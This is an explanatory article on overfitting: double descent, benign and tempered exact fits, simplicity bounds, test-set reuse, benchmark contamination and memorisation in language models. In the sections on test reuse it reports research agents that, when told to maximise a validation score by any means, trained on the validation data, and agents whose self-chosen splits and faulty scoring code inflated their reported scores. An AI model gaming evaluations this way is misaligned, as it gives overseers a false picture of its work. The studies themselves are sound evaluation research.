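### A second descent cannot occur at the training inputs

A year later, Curth pointed out that the U-shaped diagram and the double descent curve often describe different errors. Much of classical statistics, including Mallows' Cp, deals with the same-inputs error. For an exact fit, that error is always twice the noise variance, because the old noise in the prediction and the new noise in the outcome each add the noise variance once. The error is therefore the same for every model past the threshold, as the last column of the table above shows, and can't fall a second time.

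Curth checked this with a regression on 100 training cases, in which only the first 50 input variables mattered. The error at new inputs rose to a peak and then fell. The error on new outcomes at the training inputs was U-shaped below the interpolation threshold and flat above it.

This removes the conflict for anyone who will see the same inputs again. That happens in designed experiments and when records are coarse. For example, if researchers record only whether people are over or under 50, many people share the same recorded inputs. But the conflict remains for most users of machine learning, because they want predictions for new inputs, and the textbooks that teach them the U-shaped diagram apply it to new inputs too.

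The argument also explains only part of the history. Breiman and Freedman studied the new-inputs error of the same Gaussian model in 1983, as Belkin, Hsu and Xu note, but only up to p = n. They studied the right kind of error but missed the second descent because it occurs beyond that point.

### Does deep learning need its own theory?

Wilson accepts that double descent occurs at new inputs, but denies that it is mysterious or special to neural networks. Wilson shows the same pattern of errors in a ResNet and a simple linear model, and attributes it to a "soft inductive bias", meaning that a model can represent almost any rule but is biased towards simple ones. One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial of degree 15 with a larger penalty on each higher power of x, so that the fit uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. On three test problems, this polynomial predicted at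 least as well as unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and 15 at every sample size.

Wilson also cites mathematical guarantees that depend on the compressed size of a fitted model, not on its number of parameters. Suppose a network trained on 50,000 cases compresses to 8,000 bits. With 95 per cent confidence, its error rate on new cases is at most 24 percentage points above its training error, even if it has a billion parameters. Such a guarantee shows that a huge model need not predict badly, but it is only an upper limit, and the actual error could be anywhere below it. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks beyond the threshold compress to smaller sizes, and calls the reason for this an open question. That leaves a large gap in the explanation, because the second descent depends on the preference for simple rules.

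Wilson tracks double descent with effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the directions in which changing the parameters would noticeably raise the training loss. Curth and colleagues object that this count does not fall beyond the threshold in linear regression. They are right for independent Gaussian inputs, where the count approaches n as inputs are added. But it does fall in Wilson's own linear example, where every input is the outcome plus separate noise. So even among linear models, this measure of simplicity does not fall in every second descent.

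Linear models have the same curve, so deep learning isn't needed to produce it, but the cause in deep networks could still be different. That question is unsettled, according to two recent papers by physicists. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes rigorous results for linear and related models and says that a complete theory "remains elusive". In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) write that existing approaches do not fully explain why error keeps falling once training error is zero.

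Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, come closest to testing this directly. They trained small image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 after replacing every training label with a random one. Such labels are unpredictable, so the best possible log loss is 2.303, which a model achieves by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10 per cent. Near the threshold, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they were confident and usually wrong. Cheng and Spiegel also approximated a Bayesian analysis by averaging the predictions of eight random searches through the possible weights, and the averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303 at the same width. With 20 per cent random labels, the averaged predictions again had no pronounced peak.

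This agrees with the linear account, in which the peak is mostly variance. But the Bayesian version also penalised large weights, so averaging may not explain the whole effect. Cheng and Spiegel also averaged ordinary networks. With 20 per cent random labels, averaging 32 networks was enough to stop the error rate rising between two widths near the peak. With entirely random labels, the log loss still rose towards the peak when they averaged 16 networks.

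Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, question how much double descent matters in practice. They call it an edge case that suitable regularisation removes, and note that studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it. They still value the research for making people re-examine ideas such as the bias-variance trade-off. The language-model evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that sees each text about once never comes near an exact fit. Models trained on many repetitions of scarce text may come closer, and Kim and colleagues found that in this setting a larger model did worse than a smaller one until they retuned the training.

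## Can overfitting be harmless?

On the classical view, a network that can fit any labels whatsoever should not be expected to predict well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on the photographs of CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with random ones. Random labels have no connection with the photographs, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. The table gives percentages of correct answers without weight decay or random cropping of the photographs:

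| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

Guessing would be right on 10 per cent of new photographs. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95 per cent of a million random labels, and Zhang and colleagues did not have to adjust the training settings.

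The Inception network has a generalisation gap of 14 points when trained on true labels and 90 points when trained on random ones, although its size and training procedure are the same. A guarantee that depends only on the network's capacity has to allow for the 90-point gap, so it can't explain why the gap is only 14 points with true labels. Weight decay and random cropping help, but they don't explain most of the network's success either, because together they raised its test accuracy only from 86 to 89 per cent.

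Most of the original labels are correct, so this result shows only that an exact fit can predict well when there is little noise to fit. Zhang and colleagues also replaced a share of the labels with random ones. The networks still fitted every label, but test error rose steadily to 90 per cent as the share of random labels increased. The networks had learned from the remaining signal, but fitting the noise made their predictions worse. Theorists who study "benign overfitting" look for a stronger result, in which a method fits noise exactly and yet, given enough data, predicts as well as the best possible rule.

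### How a model can hide noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution does this. Suppose that y = 2x plus noise with a variance of 1, and that an analyst has 100 observations of y and x, where x has a variance of 1. The analyst adds useless inputs, all independent and normally distributed, and takes the minimum-norm fit. The approximate results are:

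| Useless inputs | Variance of each | Training error | New-inputs error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 4.97 |

The third model fits all the noise and predicts almost as well as the ordinary regression in the first row. With 10,000 useless inputs, each observation's pattern of values is nearly uncorrelated with those of the other 99. The fit can remove the error at one observation by adding a small multiple of that observation's pattern to the coefficients. At that observation, the small changes add up to the whole error. A new observation's pattern has a correlation of only about 0.01 with each old one, positive or negative at random. Together, these 100 small correlations add about 100/10,000, or 0.01, to the expected squared error. Estimating the slope on x adds another 0.01.

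With 200 useless inputs the overlaps are much larger, so the noise spoils new predictions. In the last row the noise does little harm, but the signal almost disappears. The useless inputs now vary as much as x does, so the minimum-norm fit uses them to reproduce the signal as well as the noise, and the slope on x drops to about 0.02. The large models in the double descent example predicted poorly for the same reason, as all their inputs had the same variance.

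In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) describe a harmless exact fit as a simple component used for prediction plus a "spiky" component that matches the noise at the training points and contributes almost nothing elsewhere. Curth gives another example, random forests, which average many decision trees. An exactly fitting forest can act like the nearest-neighbour rule at a training point, but it averages several neighbours at a new point.

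### The three conditions

The theorem covers any pattern of input variances. Let λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on be the variances of the inputs along uncorrelated directions, from largest to smallest, in units that make the largest equal to 1. For the directions that remain after the k strongest, Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks:

r_k = (sum of the remaining λ) / (largest remaining λ),

R_k = (sum of the remaining λ)² / (sum of their squares).

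Both equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least b times the number of observations n, where b is a constant. It marks the boundary between strong directions and weak ones. The noise then raises the expected error by an amount within constant factors of

s² × (k*/n + n/R_k*),

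where s² is the noise variance. The exact fit approaches the best linear rule if three ratios tend to zero as n grows:

- r₀/n, which requires the total variance of the inputs to be small compared with the number of observations, so that the fit preserves the signal;
- k*/n, which requires few strong directions, because each of them costs about as much as a parameter in ordinary regression;
- n/R_k*, which requires far more weak directions than observations, without a few dominating the rest, so that the noise spreads thinly.

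In the third row of the table, the ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 if b is at most 100. The last two add up to 0.02, which is the amount by which the error exceeds the noise variance. In the fourth row, the first ratio is 100, which explains why the signal is lost.

These conditions are hard to meet if the inputs have infinitely many directions whose variances stay fixed as the data grow. The variances must then shrink only just fast enough to have a finite sum. For example, the kth variance can be 1/(k log²(k + 1)) but not 1/k^1.01, which shrinks too fast. Many more patterns work if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of observations, which Bartlett and colleagues consider the more typical case. They leave the extension to deep networks as an open problem. The theorem assumes independent components, and this assumption fails even for very wide networks that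 behave almost like linear models.

### What happens as the data grow

People who collect more photographs don't usually increase the number of pixels in each. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore ask what happens to a method's risk when the sample grows and the task stays the same. They distinguish three outcomes:

| Class | Risk as the sample grows | Exact fits in this class |
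|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the Bayes error | Weighted averages whose weights become infinite at the training points |
| Tempered | Settles at a finite level above the Bayes error | Nearest-neighbour rule |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit, or in classification approaches the error of guessing | A polynomial with just enough terms to pass through every point |

Noise can do limited but permanent harm to the nearest-neighbour rule. With enough data, the closest training case is almost identical to the new case, so the two have nearly the same true mean. The expected squared error therefore approaches 2s², twice the Bayes error. Every exact fit has this same error of 2s² when the training inputs recur. More data can't reduce the limit, because the rule never averages cases. Averaging the ten nearest cases would lower it to 1.1s², and letting the number of neighbours grow with log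 n would make the rule benign, but neither version fits the training data exactly.

The classes describe learning methods, not single fitted models, and they don't require an exact fit. Fitting a flat line to the five-point example is also tempered, because with more data its risk would settle at 6.33, well above the Bayes error of 1. The excess comes from underfitting, so a tempered method isn't necessarily an overfitting one. Mallinar and colleagues use the term tempered "overfitting" only when the method fits its data exactly.

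They also analysed kernel regression, which builds a curve from bumps centred on the training cases. With sharply pointed bumps (Laplace kernels), exact fits are tempered, and the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of input dimensions. With smooth Gaussian bumps, exact fits are catastrophic. A fixed ridge penalty makes either kind benign, though the curve then no longer passes through every point. The calculation relies on an approximation from statistical physics that agreed well with their simulations.

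In one study, neural networks that fitted noisy labels exactly showed tempered overfitting, meaning that the noise did limited but lasting harm. In one experiment, the researchers flipped some of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and trained image classifiers to tell animals from vehicles. Flipping more labels caused more test errors, and the harm persisted as the training set grew. Across the study's classification experiments, each extra percentage point of flipped labels seemed to add about one point of test error in large samples. The nearest-neighbour rule would do the same, since it copies the label of the closest case.

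Networks that stopped training early did much better. On a task with photographs of the digits 0 and 1, their test error approached zero as the sample grew, even with many flipped labels. In another experiment, the correct prediction was the same for every input, and the labels differed only because of noise. The network's test error was close to the minimum early in training, but once training error had fallen below the noise variance, test error rose for the rest of the run.

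These experiments used data sets of at most moderate size, and nobody can observe an infinite sample. Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether exact fits by networks are benign or catastrophic on other tasks. Theory suggests they could be either. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a proof that two-layer networks overfit benignly on a simple task when the number of input dimensions exceeds roughly n² log n, but that their overfitting is only tempered in one dimension. It also cites a result that exact fits by minimum-norm networks with a single input are tempered when measured by absolute error and catastrophic when measured by squared error.

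### The dispute over the name

Curth calls "benign overfitting" a tautology, evidently meaning a contradiction, because harm is already part of what overfitting means. Curth prefers "benign interpolation".

There is a good case for not calling a model overfitted if it predicts almost as well as possible. People usually use the word as a warning, and the warning would be weaker if it also applied to such models. "Interpolation" is already a neutral term for an exact fit, and whether that fit is harmful can then be judged by how the model will be used. For example, the third regression in the table has an error of 1.02 at new inputs, but if the training inputs recur with fresh outcomes, its error is 2, like that of every exact fit.

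Curth's argument is weaker where it relies on Efron and Tibshirani's measure of overfitting, the difference between prediction error and training error. An exact fit has no training error, so this difference equals its prediction error and can't be smaller than the Bayes error. The difference is 1.02 for the third regression and 0.02 for the ordinary one, although the two predict about equally well. By this measure, no exact fit to very noisy data could count as benign. Comparing prediction error with the Bayes error would support Curth's usage better.

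Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin acknowledge that people often use "overfitting" to mean both fitting the data better than one should expect and predicting badly as a result. They use the word only for the first, which they call the "literal meaning". Whether overfitting causes bad predictions is then an empirical question. Similarly, doctors call a growth a tumour whether it is benign or malignant. The literal meaning also covers a model whose training error is half the noise variance. Such a model doesn't fit the data exactly, but it has clearly fitted some of the noise.

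"Should expect" is hard to apply because it has to refer to the noise level (see the first section), which analysts often don't know. On that reading, an exact fit to noiseless data is interpolation but not overfitting.

I don't expect either side to give up its word. The choice of word matters only for benign exact fits, since both sides count tempered and catastrophic ones as overfitted.

### Does simplicity explain it?

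Many explanations of harmless exact fits rely on simplicity. A large network can fit its training data exactly in many ways, and training supposedly selects a simple one, such as a smooth curve, a model with a small norm or one with a short description. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that these explanations appeal to an older principle but lack the theorems that supported it.

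The older theorems are about whole classes of models. For example, the only property of the rules that affects the bound M × e^(−2nε²) from the first section is their number, M. A hundred bizarre rules have the same guarantee as a hundred straight lines, provided somebody chose them before seeing the data. The curves sin(ax) have only one parameter, a, but their capacity is infinite, because a suitable value of a can match any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points.

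The newer explanations attribute good prediction to a property of the single model that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such properties depend on the language used to describe the model, and that they know of no theorem linking these properties to good prediction. The regression table supports the first objection. Its last two rows could describe the same data, with the useless inputs recorded in metres in one row and centimetres in the other. The same prediction rules are available in both cases, and both use the exact fit with the smallest norm. The change of units alone raises the error from 1.02 to 4.97. Small coefficients explain the good result only if something also explains why the useless inputs came in units that made their values small.

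The second objection is more open to challenge. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, argue that good predictions from huge models don't contradict the classical theory, because the norm or the description length is the real measure of complexity. They cite a theorem about the shortest program that labels every training case correctly. A program with an error rate of ε passes n cases without a mistake with a probability of at most e^(−εn), and there are at most 2^L programs of L bits. If nobody changes the programming language after seeing the data, and no program is the beginning of another, then with 95 per cent confidence

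error rate ≤ (0.69L + 3)/n

for every program that fits all the cases. For Wilson's example of 8,000 bits and 50,000 cases, an exact fit therefore lowers the limit from 24 to 11 per cent.

This looks very much like a theorem that connects the simplicity of one model to its risk. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that some compression bounds apply to individual models, but reply that such bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to compress well, which is an assumption about the problem. They are right that this prevents the bounds from predicting success in advance. But once a network is trained, anyone can measure its compressed size, and the bound then holds whether or not the world is simple. Wilson left open why the network compresses. The classical theory has a similar gap, since it doesn't explain why a small class should contain a good rule.

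The proof partly supports Sterkenburg and colleagues. Short programs get a better guarantee because there are few of them, and any other small set chosen in advance would do as well. Noise also weakens the guarantee. If someone flips 10 per cent of the labels in a two-way classification, recording which ones takes about 0.47 bits per case. The guaranteed limit on the error rate can't fall below about 33 per cent, however large the sample, although the best possible rule is wrong on only 10 per cent of equally noisy new labels.

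*Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023) proves that overfitting is tempered when the learner chooses the shortest rule that fits the data exactly. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves the same for the smallest network that fits noisy labels, and for a network drawn at random from all those that fit. The proof uses a network that copies the true rule and adds a separate part to memorise the flipped labels. These theorems rule out catastrophic overfitting, but they don't show that fitting noise is harmless.

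Theorems about norms come closer to explaining the benign case. A bound on the generalisation gap can be useful even for exact fits to noisy data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that it can't, because the gap is never smaller than the noise level, but if the Bayes error is 10 per cent, a bound of 11 per cent on the gap would guarantee an error close to the lowest possible. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) bounds the risk of every exact fit whose norm is below a certain size, and uses this to prove that minimum-norm regression can approach the Bayes error. For the third regression, with normally distributed noise, its formula gives 1.44, apart from factors that approach 1 in large samples, while the actual error is 1.02. With the useless inputs in the other units, the formula gives 441.

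The theorems work only when a good rule is simple in the description that the method uses. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several reasons why a good rule might be simple in this sense. The world might be simple in general, though they find this explanation hard to believe, or the way people collect and label data might put simple patterns into it. More modestly, the preference for simplicity might suit particular kinds of data. They cite Teney and colleagues, who argue that the simplicity preference of common networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables.

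## Do researchers overfit the tests they reuse?

A model's test score can be misleading if researchers chose the model after repeatedly checking results on the same test set, even if the way it fits its training data is harmless. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* calls this adaptive overfitting. The amount of adaptive overfitting is the model's risk (its expected error on new data from the same distribution) minus its error on the reused test set. The calculation doesn't use training error.

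### How guesswork can score 60 per cent

Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases whose labels are coin tosses, and a researcher submits 1,000 models that guess at random. The luckiest model will be right on about 51.6 per cent of the cases. The researcher can do much better by reversing all the answers of each model that scored below half, then having the 1,000 models vote on each case. After the reversals, the models are right on about 50.4 per cent of the test cases on average, and the majority vote is right on about 60 per cent. On new cases, the vote is right only half the time.

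It is also right on about half of the training cases, because it never used them. The generalisation gap is therefore zero, and the test error is ten points below the training error. This is the opposite of the usual warning sign, a test error well above the training error.

For k models fixed before anyone sees the test set, the bound in the first section limits the damage. With 95 per cent confidence, no model's risk exceeds its measured error by more than

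ε = √(ln(20k) / 2n),

where n is the number of test cases. With 10,000 cases, ε is 1.2 percentage points for one model, 2.2 for a thousand and 2.9 for a million. The possible error grows only as √(log k / n), so a test set could survive an enormous number of looks.

This bound does not cover the vote, because the researcher assembled it after seeing the scores. To cover it, the bound has to count every model the researcher might have built in response to any set of scores. Each score can take n + 1 values, so there are (n + 1)^k possible sequences of k scores, and each could lead to a different model. The logarithm of that number, k log(n + 1), replaces log k in the bound. For a thousand scores on 10,000 cases, ε rises to 68 points, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

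*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) points out that deliberate attacks can produce errors that grow as √(k/n), so the pessimism is not just a weakness of the proof. It also shows that an attacker needs many more looks when there are more classes. The best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test photographs, started from a good existing model and gained about 3 points in 5,000 looks. A researcher who is not trying to cheat would presumably gain less.

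### Rebuilding two famous test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked what nearly ten years of reuse had done to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They went back to the original sources of the photographs, followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them, and produced 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then tested old and new models on both versions:

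| Test | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

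Every model did worse on the new images, by far too much to be sampling error, but the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. For ImageNet the figure was 1.1. The more accurate models therefore lost less. If reuse had inflated the scores, later models should have lost the most, because researchers had used the original test more often by the time they built them.

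A figure above 1 is less impressive than it seems, because a harder test lowers the score less for a model that is almost always right. Recht and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, both measured on a scale based on the normal curve. On that scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in their main table all dropped by about the same amount, between 0.42 and 0.47 standard deviations. The best models were therefore no more robust than the others, but they also didn't show the extra loss that adaptive overfitting should have caused.

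The more likely cause is that the new images were harder. Paid workers select images for ImageNet by marking the candidates that show a given object. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when workers had selected the new photographs as often as the original ones, 3.2 points lower when at least 70 per cent of workers had selected each photograph, and 2.1 points higher with the most often selected photographs.

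In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued that even the matched set was harder than the original, because few workers judged each image and the selection rates used for matching were therefore noisy. After they corrected for this, 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Recht and colleagues had warned that reuse might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. Such an effect could explain the remaining drop, but not the full 11.7 points.

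### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions let researchers check for overfitting without recreating old data. The platform normally splits a test set at random into a public and a private part, scores submissions on the public part during the contest, and reveals the private scores only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It doesn't rely on changes in ranking, because contestants with nearly equal scores can change places by chance.

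In most of the 34 competitions judged by accuracy, the average public score was within two points of the average private score, and it was lower about as often as it was higher. Five competitions had larger gaps. One of them had a split that wasn't random, three had a public or private part of 209 cases or fewer, and the data in the fifth came from only seven people. The study doesn't count these as adaptive overfitting. Adaptation should produce larger gaps among the very best submissions, but in these competitions the gaps there were smaller. This supports leaving them out, even though the theory predicts the most trouble with small test sets.

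An average over all submissions could hide overfitting by the leaders, so the study also looked at the top tenth. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, the largest gaps between public and private scores were about one point, and in one of these competitions the private scores were higher. Gaps too large to be chance were still more common than expected, especially near the top. Some mild overfitting probably occurred, but too little to change which submissions were good, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions.

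### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

This robustness has several possible explanations, and more than one could be true. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that models often make similar predictions, so a thousand of them offer fewer chances for a lucky score than a thousand unrelated ones would. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that successful strategies have short descriptions. Even after a researcher has seen many scores, the final recipe may consist of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. If so, the bound has to cover only the short recipes, not every possible history of scores.

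They tested this with AI agents because a fresh agent, unlike a human colleague, has no memory of earlier results. The experiment used eight datasets, including census tables, images and text. On each dataset, an agent called the explorer trained models for up to several hundred rounds and saw each model's score on a validation set. Whenever a model beat the previous best score, a second agent condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, then built a model from that prompt and the training data, without access to the validation set or the explorer's code.

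The reproducer beat the explorer's validation score, or came within 5 per cent of it, for 38 of 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With a blank prompt, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information. In one language-modelling run, the reproducer could recover a strategy with about 30 non-standard settings from a prompt compressed to 16 tokens, but not from one compressed to 8.

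The 5 per cent margin is wide, however. For a classifier with 94 per cent accuracy it allows a shortfall of 4.7 points, much more than the overfitting typical of Kaggle. The formal guarantee is also weak, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a validation set of 5,000 cases, the bound for a 32-token prompt is about 20 points, and it applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The explorer's scores on a third, held-out set of data that no agent saw are better evidence, and they stayed close to its validation scores on all eight datasets.

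In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer after each attempt only whether the model had set a record. They adapted this idea from *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), which proposed a competition leaderboard that gives new feedback only when a submission clearly improves on the previous best. Suppose the explorer makes 50 attempts and the seventh record has just occurred. The first attempt is always a record, so the seven records could have fallen in at most 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation cases, this limits the error in the measured score to 4.7 points. If the explorer saw every score in full, the same kind of calculation would give a limit of about 21 points.

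On all eight datasets, the explorer did at least as well on held-out data with one-bit feedback as with full scores. It had apparently made little use of the exact scores, either to make real progress or to exploit quirks of the validation set.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explorers overfit by giving them the validation data itself and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers responded by training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation score was more than 10 per cent better than their held-out score. At all 38 of these, reproducers, this time with prompts of up to 128 tokens, failed to come within 5 per cent of the validation score. They also failed at 6 of the other 64.

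This shows that compression can expose blatant cheating. It is a weaker test of the theory about short descriptions, because a reproducer without the validation data couldn't have trained on it even with a very long prompt. The agents had also stopped adapting to scores and started memorising cases, which is ordinary overfitting. A harder test would be a long search that picks up a misleading advantage of one or two points from scores alone.

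### When noise looks like overfitting

Other research agents had seemed to overfit without being told to. On a benchmark made from Kaggle competitions, their test results peaked early in the search and then declined. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, reproduced the problem with agents that chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. The agents' average percentile on the human leaderboards was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When the researchers fixed the split, hid its labels and computed the scores outside the agents' control, the averages rose to 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72.

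Choosing the final model by its score on the reused cases, rather than on unseen ones, made almost no difference. It should have given worse results if the agents had been adapting to the reused cases. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore blame lucky splits and faulty scoring code rather than memorisation. But selecting a solution because it had a lucky split still means being misled by selection, which some people would call overfitting. The result also may not hold for other agents. *Compiled Agency* (2026), a study of coding agents that write programs to play games, reports validation results that match what the theory predicts for reused test sets.

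Choosing the top scorer from many models can inflate its score even if nobody has adapted a model to the test. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this effect, known as the winner's curse, for language models. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, on which two of 173 models shared the top score of 79.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues drew 268 of the tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again. They then measured how far the new winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. Over 5,000 such draws, the excess averaged 0.9 points after an adjustment for the smaller number of tasks, which lowers the leaders' estimated accuracy to 78.3 per cent.

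That correction is small, but so are many of the gains that set new records. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, 7 times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. A developer who tries many variants and reports only the best inflates the score further. In a simulation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), this added 1.5 points with 3 variants and 4.0 points with 50.

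### Test items in the training data

Bertran and colleagues assume in their experiments that the agents learned about the validation data only through scores or prompts. They acknowledge that a language model might also have read the data during pretraining. This is called contamination, and it is often what people mean when they call a model "overfitted to benchmarks". It makes even a single test misleading, because the error on an item the model was trained on is a training error. Keeping a benchmark private can prevent contamination, but as Xu and colleagues point out, it does not remove the winner's curse.

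*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test items get into training data. Developers may collect the benchmark's files from the web, or pages that discuss its questions. They may also fine-tune a model on similar questions and answers, or include the test items on purpose to raise the score.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper by the developers of a family of open models, describes a search of all their training data for items from 208 benchmarks. A match was a shared sequence of eight words or word pieces. The highest match rate was 0.026 per cent of documents, in worked solutions used for fine-tuning. The developers removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results.

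Many test items can leak even at such a low rate, because benchmarks are tiny compared with training data. In a collection of ten million documents, 0.026 per cent would be 2,600 documents, about five times the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Contamination can look much worse in tests of finished models. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) compiles results from 2024 in which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, showed signs of contamination on six of seven multilingual benchmarks. The two findings concern different models and different quantities, a share of documents and a share of benchmarks, so they don't conflict.

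Matching sequences of words also misses paraphrases and translations. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a small model for robots and similar devices, therefore searched the model's fine-tuning data by meaning as well, and counted a match only if it asked for the same thing as the test question. Someone who has only the finished model must infer contamination from its behaviour, for instance by checking whether it can guess a wrong answer option that the tester has hidden. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no existing detection method to be consistently reliable across types of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model.

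## What does overfitting mean in everyday use?

In 2025 and 2026, people used "overfitting" to describe language models that recite books, training tasks that resemble benchmarks, an investment strategy, a martial artist's game plan and the habits of middle age. Moats & Margins Podcast's *Episode 2 Mental Models* (2026) applied it to product teams. Few of these speakers were thinking of training or test error. Most meant one of five things, only some of which are overfitting in a technical sense.

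### Reciting the training text

The headline of 新浪网's *大学生的 AI 通识课⑦｜过拟合与欠拟合* (2026), a Chinese explainer for university students, equates overfitting with learning by rote. eawe's blog post *On Overfitting* describes an overfitted model as one that has "memorised rather than generalised".

A model can memorise its training data and still predict new data well. In the coin example, a model could follow the true rule, y = 2x, everywhere except at the five recorded inputs, where it returns the recorded outcomes. It has memorised every coin toss, so its training error is zero. A new input between 0 and 4 will almost never match one of the five, so the risk is 1, the lowest any model can achieve.

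It is hard to tell from a language model's output alone whether the model has memorised something. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly states the value of 2^100. The model may have stored the answer or worked it out.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, deal with this by comparing passages from a model's training data with similar passages from outside it. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from entries written after those data ended. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been good guessing.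 For 50 tokens the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the 0.04 per cent came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

Memorisation also varies greatly between books. A similar comparison on Llama 3.1 70B gave evidence of memorisation for 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* but for practically none of another book in the training data.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, 2025) that all this stored text probably distracts language models from general patterns. The best experiment on the question found no such harm, at least from small amounts of text. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same data, but gave one model in each pair extra book passages, biographies and test questions, each shown between 1 and 256 times. The models given the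 extra texts memorised many of them, especially those repeated often, and did as well as their counterparts on tests of general ability.

The extra texts made up 0.08 per cent of the 100 billion training tokens. If a model's average loss is 2.5 per token and it learns all the extra texts perfectly, its average training loss falls by 0.002, which nobody would notice on a training curve. Larger amounts may be harmful. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance dropped substantially when repeated text exceeded 3 per cent of the data.

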